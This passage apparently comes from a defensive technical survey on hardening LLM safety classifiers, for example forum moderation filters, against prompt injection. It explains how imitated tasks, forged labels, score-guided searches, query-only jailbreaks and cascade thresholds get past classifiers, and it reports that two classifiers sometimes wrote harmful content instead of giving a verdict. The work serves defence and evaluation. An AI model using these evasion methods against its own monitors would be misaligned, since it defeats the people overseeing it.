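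StruQ combines reserved tokens with training. Its software uses the tokens to separate the trusted instruction from the data, and deletes any copies of them from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one token can join the text on either side into another. The researchers trained the model on ordinary instructions and answers, leaving half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they inserted a second instruction into the data wherever an example had any, either directly or after text imitating a finished task. The correct answer always responded only to the trusted instruction.

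With x for the attacked input and y⁺ for the correct answer, training minimises

L = −log π(y⁺ | x)

where π is the probability that the model assigns. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, StruQ reduced the success of every hand-written attack to 1% or less, but optimised tokens still succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 97% before. Answer quality barely changed.

SecAlign adds the answer that the model should avoid. Its developers take the planted instruction from another training example, so they already have the response to it, y⁻, and need no human labelling. They apply direct preference optimisation, the method that GuardReasoner's second stage also uses:

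L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here π₀ is the model before this training, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls when the correct answer gains probability relative to the wrong one. On Llama 3 8B, the strongest optimised attack succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% against StruQ and 8% against SecAlign.

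SecAlign's advantage over StruQ may not carry over to a classifier that returns only a label. When the output is a long text, raising the probability of one answer does little to lower the probability of a particular wrong one. With only two labels, raising the probability of one lowers the other's by the same amount. If d is the log of the odds of the right label over the wrong one, and d₀ is its value before training, StruQ's loss becomes −log σ(d) and SecAlign's becomes −log σ(β(d − d₀)), so both push d upwards. The difference between the two methods could still matter for a reasoning-based classifier, which writes a long chain of reasoning before its label, but neither study tested one.

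Some attacks also still succeed against both defences. The researchers trained them on injections placed at the end of the data. On a larger benchmark, one attack succeeded against SecAlign 6.5% of the time when the injection was at the end and 11.0% when it was at the start. False criteria, which contain no instruction, still worked against both defences in tests by Liu, Tang and Tung.

Newer methods change how the model treats the boundary. *LTBD* (2026) trains the internal representations of the boundary tokens. *Heads of Security* (2026) trains gates that control how much attention each part of the model gives to trusted and untrusted text. An attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 97% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, 85% against SecAlign and 10% against the gates. The gates are therefore worth testing on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is derived from gpt-oss-20b.

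Kanwat found that a boundary did little without training. When he placed two reserved tokens around the content in Shieldstral's input and left the model unchanged, the bypass rate was 76.8%, compared with 75.0% without the tokens. In *StruQ*, where the model was trained, the type of boundary made little difference. With the filter in place, attacks that imitated the boundary succeeded at most 1% of the time, whether it consisted of reserved tokens or ordinary text.

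### Training the classifier to score the worst part

StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to answer as if the planted text were absent. That would be wrong for a safety classifier, because the added text is part of what it has to judge and may itself break the policy. Kanwat therefore trains the classifier to score the content at least as high as its most harmful part. With f₀ for the original classifier's score, c for the content and S(c) for its parts,

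target(c) = max( f₀(c), max f₀(s) over all parts s in S(c) )

Suppose an attacker adds an imitated task to a harmful request. The original classifier scores the whole content 0.02, the request alone 0.99 and the harmless substitute 0.00. The target is max(0.02, 0.99, 0.00) = 0.99. If q is the score that the model in training gives to the whole content and t is the target, the loss is

L = −t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q)

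The loss is about 3.87 at q = 0.02 and about 0.06 at q = 0.99, so training pushes the score for the attacked content up towards the score for the request alone.

The maximum includes the whole content because parts that are harmless separately can be harmful together. If the original classifier scored two halves of a post 0.1 and 0.2 but the complete post 0.9, the target would be 0.9. Clean content has no separate parts, so its target is its original score.

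Kanwat generates the training attacks himself, so he knows where each part begins and ends. The finished classifier takes the content in one piece and needs no list of labels. The training set contained 5,000 items, each included once clean and twice with added text, usually an attack. Another 1,250 harmless texts with label-like structure trained the model not to flag a post for its structure alone. Training a small add-on to the model with these 16,250 examples took about 17 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

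For the main test, Kanwat used label formats, substitute texts and imitated questions that were absent from training. The table compares the result with the measures that require fewer resources. He trained the version without boundary tokens twice, so its result is a range.

| Defence | Bypass rate, new attacks | Harmless structured text flagged | Harmless text flagged when it carries a harmless imitated task |
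|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Label detector | 23.2% | 58.6% | 87.5% |
| Scoring each part separately | 23.4% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Boundary tokens, untrained | 76.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Training | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Training and boundary tokens | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Training accounted for nearly all of the improvement, while adding boundary tokens changed the bypass rate by less than one percentage point. Kanwat designed this test after seeing a first round of results, which makes it weaker evidence than a test fixed in advance. The test also covers only attacks placed after the request. Only 162 of the 10,000 training examples with added text put an imitated task before the request. An attacker who searches against the trained classifier's score can still bypass it.

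On ordinary content, the share of harmful items flagged fell slightly, from 47.1% to between 46.4% and 46.7%, and the share of harmless items flagged also fell slightly. The samples were too small to rule out a larger loss in detection. For the version with boundary tokens, the 95% interval for the change in detection runs from a 5.0-point loss to a 4.8-point gain.

The method can't fix the original classifier's mistakes, because the training target comes from that classifier's scores. Combining Kanwat's bypass rates with the misses on clean content gives a total miss rate of about 88% before training and 54% after. Most of the remaining misses are requests that Shieldstral marks as safe even without an attack.

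Training increased false positives more on other classifiers. On Llama Guard 3 1B, it cut the bypass rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the classifier then flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that contained a harmless imitated task, up from 2.4%. On Qwen3Guard, this false positive rate rose from 10.5% to 25.9%. Kanwat doesn't know why. Few forum members would write such texts, but people on a site for sharing prompts might often. A developer of such a site should measure this rate before using the method.

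### What ordinary adversarial training misses

The usual way to harden a classifier is to train it on attacked examples with their true labels. Kanwat did this with the same examples. He also tried training the classifier to match the original classifier's score for each item without the added text.

| Version of Shieldstral | Bypass rate | Harmful items flagged, no attack | Harmless items flagged, no attack | Harmful text flagged after an imitated task |
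|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 100% |
| Trained on the maximum score | 1.2–2.0% | 46.4–46.7% | 5.2–5.3% | 100% |
| Trained on the original item's score | 2.2% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Trained on true labels | 0.9–1.1% | 83.3–84.6% | 12.6–14.9% | 8.0–8.6% |

(These bypass rates come from an easier test for the defences, with one fixed substitute and question per type of attack, so they differ from those in the previous table.)

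In the last column, the content begins with harmless text, continues with an imitated task and ends with something harmful. The original classifier flags it because its verdict depends on the text at the end. Two of the trained versions nearly always classify it as safe. They seem to have learned to ignore everything from an imitated task onward, so an attacker can now hide harmful text there.

Suppose the harmless opening scores 0.02 alone and the harmful ending scores 0.99. A target based only on the original item would be 0.02, so training would reward the classifier for overlooking the ending. Using the maximum of the two scores, 0.99, as the target avoids this. The classifier trained on the maximum still flagged 95.5% to 98.7% of these texts when the substitutes were new to it.

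Some recent defences for general models use a training target like the one that failed here. In *RAISED* (2026), a model reads a tool result containing a planted instruction and learns to reproduce the predictions that a frozen copy made without that instruction. In *SecOPD* (2026), the model writes its own answer to the attacked input, and a frozen copy scores each token based on the clean input. This target suits a model that should carry on with the user's task, but applying it unchanged to a safety classifier might create the same blind spot.

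Training on true labels raised the share of harmful items flagged from 47% to about 84%. Its total miss rate under these attacks would be about 17%, compared with 54% for Kanwat's method. Part of the difference comes from flagging more of everything, as the false-positive rate more than doubled. Training and test items also came from the same public datasets, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those datasets. Kanwat kept no individual clean scores for this comparison, so he can't tell which version catches more harmful items at the same false-positive rate.

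A developer might combine the two by first training a better classifier on true labels and then using that classifier's scores to compute the maximum. Kanwat didn't try this or train a reasoning-based classifier. For gpt-oss-safeguard, which returns a label instead of a score, taking the maximum would mean flagging the content if the original model flags the whole or any part of it. The developer would also need a chain of thought to train on, perhaps the one the model wrote about the part it flagged.

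### Reflect-Guard: reasoning about disguised requests

Two other projects try to make the reasoning itself more robust. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama Guard 3 8B to write a short analysis before its verdict. They gave GPT-4o-mini 1,000 prompts, 773 of them harmful, each with its correct label. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini wrote two to four sentences on whether the prompt uses a disguise, such as role-play or a fictional setting, what its purpose is and which details show this. Training the classifier to reproduce the analysis and the label took about an hour on one graphics card.

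The researchers tested the resulting classifier on 1,699 prompts from WildGuardTest, 796 of which use an adversarial framing, and on 282 jailbreaks from JailbreakBench. They also trained other versions to isolate parts of the design.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 8B | F1, WildGuardTest | Disguised harmful prompts caught | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.0% | 51.3% | 10.3% |
| Asked to reflect, no training | 76.1% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
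| Trained on labels only | 86.0% | 84.5% | 0% |
| Trained on analyses written without the label | 83.6% | 84.8% | 1.1% |
| Reflect-Guard | 84.2% | 92.1% | 1.8% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on labels. The model trained this way had the highest F1 and caught every jailbreak without writing any reasoning. Reflect-Guard added a further 7.6 points on disguised prompts, but only when GPT-4o-mini had seen the correct label before writing its analyses. Analyses written without the label added 0.3 points.

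Going by the published rates, Reflect-Guard caught about 26 more disguised harmful prompts than the label-only version but wrongly flagged about 50 more harmless ones. Because the model became less ready to flag undisguised prompts, Lin and colleagues argue that it has learned to recognise adversarial framing. That may be true, but harmless prompts can use similar framing, so recognising it isn't enough to identify harm. For example, Reflect-Guard flagged a harmless prompt that asked it to play an editor reviewing a controversial article.

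Lin and colleagues report that false positives rose from 34 with the original classifier to 142, though their precision and recall figures imply about 44 for the original. The false-positive rate on WildGuardTest therefore rose to 15% from 4% or 5%, depending on which count is used. All the results come from a single training run.

The jailbreaks included optimised tokens, fixed templates and prompts refined by another model. Reflect-Guard improved most on the refined prompts, where detection rose from 75.6% to 95.1%. But all the jailbreaks were designed to attack Vicuna, a chat model, rather than Reflect-Guard. Reflect-Guard's mistakes suggest how someone might attack it directly. When it missed a harmful prompt, its analysis typically accepted the prompt's framing that the purpose was educational or harmless.

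### The dual-hypothesis framework: arguing both sides

A classifier that follows a single line of reasoning may settle on an interpretation too early. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* presents Arbiter, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that first writes the best case that a prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe. It compares the two, names the stronger one, and returns a label. For unsafe prompts, it also quotes the words that justify the label. The same Llama model wrote the reasoning examples used to train it, so the method doesn't need a larger teacher model.

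The reasoning is limited to 88 tokens, 24 for each case and 40 for the comparison. Ordinary training averages the loss over every token, so a one-token label in an output of nearly 100 tokens has about 1% of the influence. Arbiter's training instead averages the loss within each part of the output, then adds the averages with separate weights. The label and the quoted words get a weight of 1.0, the choice of the stronger case 0.5 and the reasoning 0.1. Two smaller terms cover formatting and the agreement between the comparison and the correct label.

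The table shows F1 for versions trained on the Aegis 2.0 dataset. The other two test sets were not part of their training.

| Reasoning | Loss | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 83.9% | 82.8% | 71.5% |
| Single line | Ordinary | 83.6% | 79.8% | 58.7% |
| Single line | Separate averages | 86.8% | 83.3% | 70.4% |
| Both sides | Ordinary | 77.8% | 81.6% | 68.6% |
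| Both sides | Separate averages | 87.1% | 84.4% | 71.9% |

Changing the loss improved scores more than arguing both sides did. With separate averages, arguing the second side added 0.3 to 1.4 points. With the ordinary loss, both forms of reasoning scored lower than no reasoning on all three tests. The experiment did not include a version with separate averages and no reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning helps. Reasoning also makes the classifier slower. Arbiter took 0.664 seconds per prompt, while a classifier without reasoning took 0.067.

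Arbiter's developers tested the robustness of a version trained on WildGuardMix. It caught 96.2% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak and flagged 7.6% of the harmless prompts. An earlier classifier, AprielGuard, caught about as many jailbreaks but flagged 31% of the harmless prompts. Many of the researchers who created WildGuardMix also created WildJailbreak, so the test prompts may resemble the training data. Arbiter wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words.

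Two checks bear on whether Arbiter's verdict follows from its reasoning. Human annotators read 200 outputs and found that the label contradicted the written comparison in about 15%. The comparison reached the correct conclusion in only about 80%, so reading it would sometimes mislead a moderator about the verdict. In the second check, the developers deleted the words Arbiter quoted as evidence, and its average probability for "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the dataset. The developers take this as evidence that the quotations are faithful, but deleting harmful words also makes a prompt less harmful, so a classifier that never quoted them should lower its score too.

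Neither project tested its classifier against imitated tasks, claimed verdicts, false rules or forged reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained chat models to recover when a chain of reasoning goes wrong, but neither project did this for its classifier. Arguing both sides might help against a forged argument, because the classifier must also produce the opposite case. It could also help the attacker, because Arbiter always searches for the strongest reason to call a prompt safe, and the prompt can supply one.

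## Retesting against an adaptive attacker and deciding what the verdict may control

A developer who reruns the old attacks on a retrained classifier learns only whether those attacks still work, but the cheat seller can try others. The person who retests the classifier needs to know how the forum hardened it, because a cheat seller who knows this can look for whatever the training left out. For instance, anyone who had read the list behind Kanwat's label detector could have switched to labels in another language.

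When testers don't know how the defence works, their results partly measure how long it takes them to figure that out. That delay helps the forum only until someone leaks or publishes the details. A fixed list of attacks is an even weaker test, because the attacks are usually older than the defence and can't change when they fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

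### Kanwat's retest on 50 items

Kanwat retested a version of Shieldstral that he had trained to score content at least as high as its most harmful part. He used 50 harmful items that the classifier flags without an attack and assumed an attacker who knows the training method, has the weights and can see the score.

One test ran the same list of 684 attacks on every item. In another, a search program used the score to decide what to try next, with at most 300 attempts per item. In a control run, the search program could add only harmless text, with no imitated task. The table shows how many of the 50 items got past each version.

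| Version of Shieldstral | Fixed list | Search guided by the score | Same search, harmless text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Trained | 4 | 47 | 26 |
| Trained, with boundary tokens | 4 | 34 | Not tested |

The search that Kanwat added after the fixed list got past the trained classifier on 94% of items, with fewer than half as many attempts on each. On the fixed list, the classifier's bypass rate was 8% (95% interval 3% to 19%). The version with boundary tokens had the same rate, within the 20% limit Kanwat had set for it in advance, so he would have reported a success if he had used only the fixed list.

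A third attack, which used gradients to optimise tokens, succeeded against the trained classifier on all 20 items tested. That raised the number of items on which at least one attack succeeded to 49 out of 50. Kanwat didn't run this attack on the version with boundary tokens, so 34 is a minimum for that version. The drop from 47 to 34 is the only result in his study where boundary tokens clearly help, and it comes from a single training run of each version.

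### Gaps in the training, and what the score gave away

In 34 of the 47 successful attacks against the trained classifier, the imitated task came before the harmful request, a position that was rare in the training examples. Every successful attack also used an ordinary user prompt as the substitute text, whereas the training examples drew theirs from pools of stock sentences. The training examples therefore included little that resembled these attacks, though the experiment doesn't show whether the position or the prompts mattered more.

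A developer could add both to the next round of training. Nobody has tested whether this would be enough, and a new search might find a third gap. The retest has to include a new search against the updated version, because rerunning only the 47 successful attacks would be another test against a fixed list.

The 26 items that the classifier wrongly cleared when only harmless text was added are harder to dismiss, because a classifier that had learned to ignore every imitated task might still have cleared them. Limited training coverage may also be part of the reason here, since only 203 of the 10,000 training examples with added text had no imitated task.

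The same control gives some idea of how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts and a visible score. The first attempt on each item, made before the program received any score, got past the original classifier on 28% of items and the trained one on 6%. After up to 300 guided attempts, the figures were 70% and 52%. Training helped a lot against a single attempt, but much less against an attacker who could keep adjusting.

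(If every attempt had an independent 6% chance, 300 of them would have succeeded on practically every item. The classifier held out on 24, so some items must be far harder to get past it than others.)

It isn't clear how much of the increase came from the score, because Kanwat didn't make 300 attempts without it. It's also unclear how much of the jump from 4 items to 47 came from feedback, because the search also had better material, including 500 ordinary prompts that the fixed list lacked.

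He also ran these attacks only on Shieldstral, which writes no reasoning. gpt-oss-safeguard returns a label and no score, but an attacker may still get feedback from it. If the classifier samples its reasoning and a seller's post gets through on 5 of 20 identical submissions, the seller can roughly estimate how likely it is to be flagged and see whether the next draft does better.

### Hiding scores, limiting attempts and adding a second classifier

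The forum can also make the seller's search harder and limit what he gains from a wrong verdict, though the evidence for such measures is uneven.

| Measure | Tested | Only reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Hide scores and reasoning | A search that saw scores did far better than a fixed list | How much worse the search would do without them |
| Limit repeated attempts | An attack that saw only verdicts needed at least 660,000 queries | That suspensions would stop such an attack |
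| Combine classifiers that fail differently | One such pair beat a costlier combination at protecting a chat model | That a pair would help the forum |
| Authorize irreversible actions separately | No direct test | That an attacker who fools the classifier still lacks permission |
| Retest after every change | New versions and new policy wording change the results | How much retesting each change needs |

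The forum should tell the seller only whether his post appears. A chain of thought may help him even more than a score, since it can include the exact phrase that broke a rule. If the forum uses gpt-oss-safeguard, which the seller can run at home, the forum would also have to rely on its private policy wording or extra training to make the deployed classifier behave differently from his copy.

Hiding the classifier's score doesn't stop a patient attacker. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports an automated attack that defeated classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI while seeing only which inputs they blocked. The attack took about 660,000 queries against one and 800,000 against the other, and cost a few hundred dollars each time. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans.

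A forum would notice 660,000 posts from one seller, but might miss them if he used thousands of accounts. UK AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one. The forum could, for example, count similar flagged posts across all accounts.

A second classifier helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If the software flags a post when either classifier does, the share of attacks that get through is

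b = b₁ × P(second fooled | first fooled)

where b₁ is the first classifier's bypass rate. If each classifier lets through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. If they fail on the same posts, 10% still get through. The false flags add up in the meantime. Two classifiers that each flag 5% of harmless posts could together flag up to 10%. Jing and colleagues saw this cost when they required two models to agree before approving a request.

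*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a pair of this kind, combining a small separate classifier with a linear probe on the internal values of Claude Sonnet 4, the chat model being protected. When every system was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the pair resisted attacks better than a combination of separate classifiers that used more compute. One likely reason is that a probe and a separate classifier use different evidence, though the comparison doesn't prove this.

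An attacker can also exploit how the software combines the two classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade in which a cheap probe decides the clear cases and sends those that score between two thresholds to a language model. This saves money, but an attack that pushes the probe's score below the lower threshold never reaches the language model. Forum operators worried about deliberate attacks may prefer to run both classifiers on every post, or at least on posts from new accounts.

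Even with an adaptive attacker, the retest has to target the whole system. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that layered classifiers stopped every ordinary attack on one set of harmful requests, but failed against an attack that defeated the layers in stages.

### One million posts, 1,000 of them harmful

A classifier that nobody attacks can still produce more flags than people can check. Suppose the forum receives a million posts a month and 0.1% of them are harmful. The trained Shieldstral flagged up to 46.7% of harmful items and 5.3% of harmless ones in Kanwat's clean test. (Those were benchmark items, so real posts would give different rates.)

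| Posts | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 467 | 533 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | about 52,950 | about 946,050 | 999,000 |

With h for the share of posts that are harmful, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

hR / (hR + (1 − h)F)

Here, 467 of about 53,400 flagged posts are harmful, or 0.9%. At one minute per post, reviewing every flag would take about 890 hours a month, which is the work of five or six full-time moderators and nearly two hours for each harmful post found. The moderators would see about 113 harmless posts for every harmful one, which may make them careless. Anthropic's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

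The forum could hide flagged posts automatically instead. That makes sense only if hiding one harmful post is worth wrongly hiding 113 harmless ones. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%. Raising the threshold lowers that rate, but also lowers recall.

Moderators with limited time should still read flagged posts first, because a flagged post is about nine times as likely to be harmful as a random one.

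A slower reasoning-based classifier could check the flagged posts before moderators do. If it cleared 95% of the harmless posts and 10% of the harmful ones, moderators would receive about 3,070 posts, 420 of them harmful, and could read them in 51 hours. However, the forum would miss another 47 harmful posts. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning stage of Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code similarly produced far fewer false positives and more misses.

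Neither arrangement recovers the 533 harmful posts that the first classifier cleared. A random check of 10,000 cleared posts would find only five or six of them. User reports would probably find them faster, at least when the offers annoy other players.

If the harmful posts came from people who can run the guided search, with its 94% bypass rate, the classifier would catch about 28 of the 1,000 instead of 467. Moderators would still have about 52,950 harmless posts to read, so they could hardly tell from their workload that anything had changed.

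### Separate permission for actions that can't be undone

A moderator can restore a hidden post, and the forum can remove a cheat offer a day late. But if a classifier wrongly approves payment of a false invoice, the company may never get the money back. An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, so a low average bypass rate gives little protection.

Kanwat advises developers never to act on a classifier's verdict alone. For the invoice, this means the classifier can block the payment but can't authorize it. After a "safe" verdict, the software pays only if it also finds a valid record in the approval system.

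This argument holds only if the attacker cannot create the record. It fails if the agent can operate the approval page, as it could in *The Agent Clicks Approve*. None of the studies discussed here measures how many losses such a rule prevents.

The software also needs a rule for output that isn't a verdict. Young found that two of the ten classifiers he tested, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, sometimes wrote harmful content in response to a prompt instead of classifying it. An application should hold any item without a valid verdict and never show the classifier's output to users.

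### What can change after an update

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrains its classifier whenever customers or testers find a new kind of threat. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated process that writes new training examples and retrains a 1.7-billion-parameter model in 16 to 24 hours. Between April and June 2026, the process handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a less common language and passed them to people.

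The system releases a new version only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on every earlier threat. If F1 on the new threat is below 90%, the system writes new training data. If the version fails in any other way, the system tries a round of reinforcement learning, and a person takes over after a second failure.

A developer should retest everything after a repair, because the repair can make the classifier worse at detecting attacks it didn't target. In the fifth update, which targeted role-play, reinforcement learning raised F1 on role-play from 93.5% to 98.4% and also improved it on the earlier threats, but F1 on requests disguised in mathematical symbols fell from 73.2% to 68.7%. Sangfor's rule didn't cover that disguise yet, because the classifier had not been trained on it.

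The rule has other gaps. It compares each version only with the one before, so a classifier could lose 4 points on the same threat in every update and still pass, although this didn't happen in the six updates that Ming and colleagues report. The rule also relies on F1, which can hide false flags. Before its role-play update, the original classifier caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones, and its F1 was still 84.1%. Finally, the rule doesn't require a search for attacks against the new version.

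Changes to the policy also require a retest. When Kanwat ran six types of attack under three differently worded policies, the bypass rate changed by up to 6.8 points on three classifiers and by up to 13.7 points on ShieldGemma. Changing the threshold or the way the software reads the output can matter as much. For example, the bypass rate of two attacks on gpt-oss-safeguard depended on which verdict the software read.

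### A release rule with three limits

Separate limits on misses and false flags avoid the problem with F1. In the abstract of a conference talk, SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a new model ships only if recall holds and false positives stay within a budget. A classifier that people will attack also needs a limit on adaptive bypass. With M, F and B for the three limits, the forum would release a version only if

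m⁺ ≤ M, f⁺ ≤ F and b⁺ ≤ B

where m is the clean miss rate, f is the false-positive rate and b is the bypass rate when a tester who knows the defence tries several kinds of attack on each item. The plus sign means the upper end of the 95% interval, so that a version can't pass just because the test was small.

Suppose the forum's moderators have 50 hours a month for review. At one minute per post, they can read 3,000, which puts the limit on false flags at about 0.3%. The other two limits in the table are invented.

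| Rate | Example limit | Trained Shieldstral | Upper end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean misses | 30% | 53.3% | about 57% |
| False flags | 0.3% | 5.3% | about 7% |
| Adaptive bypass | 20% | 98% | 100% |

The trained Shieldstral fails on all three, though it would have passed the third on the fixed list. The forum could still use it to sort the review queue. Adding the imagined second classifier would cut false flags to about 0.3% but raise misses to 58%.

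Showing that a classifier meets a strict limit requires a large test. A tester needs at least 73 items with no successful attack to show that the adaptive bypass rate is below 5%, and about 1,280 harmless posts with no false flags to show that the false-flag rate is below 0.3%. Kanwat's 699 harmless items would have been too few to show the latter even if none had been flagged.

The forum's operators have to choose the limits, because they are responsible for both the cheats that stay up and the members whose posts disappear. Developers and testers can explain the trade-offs of each limit, but a developer who also chose the limits could set them so that the new version passes. The operators should write the limits down before the test starts, with a separate set for each action that a verdict can trigger. A false-positive rate that is acceptable for delaying a post by an hour would be far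 too high for banning a member.
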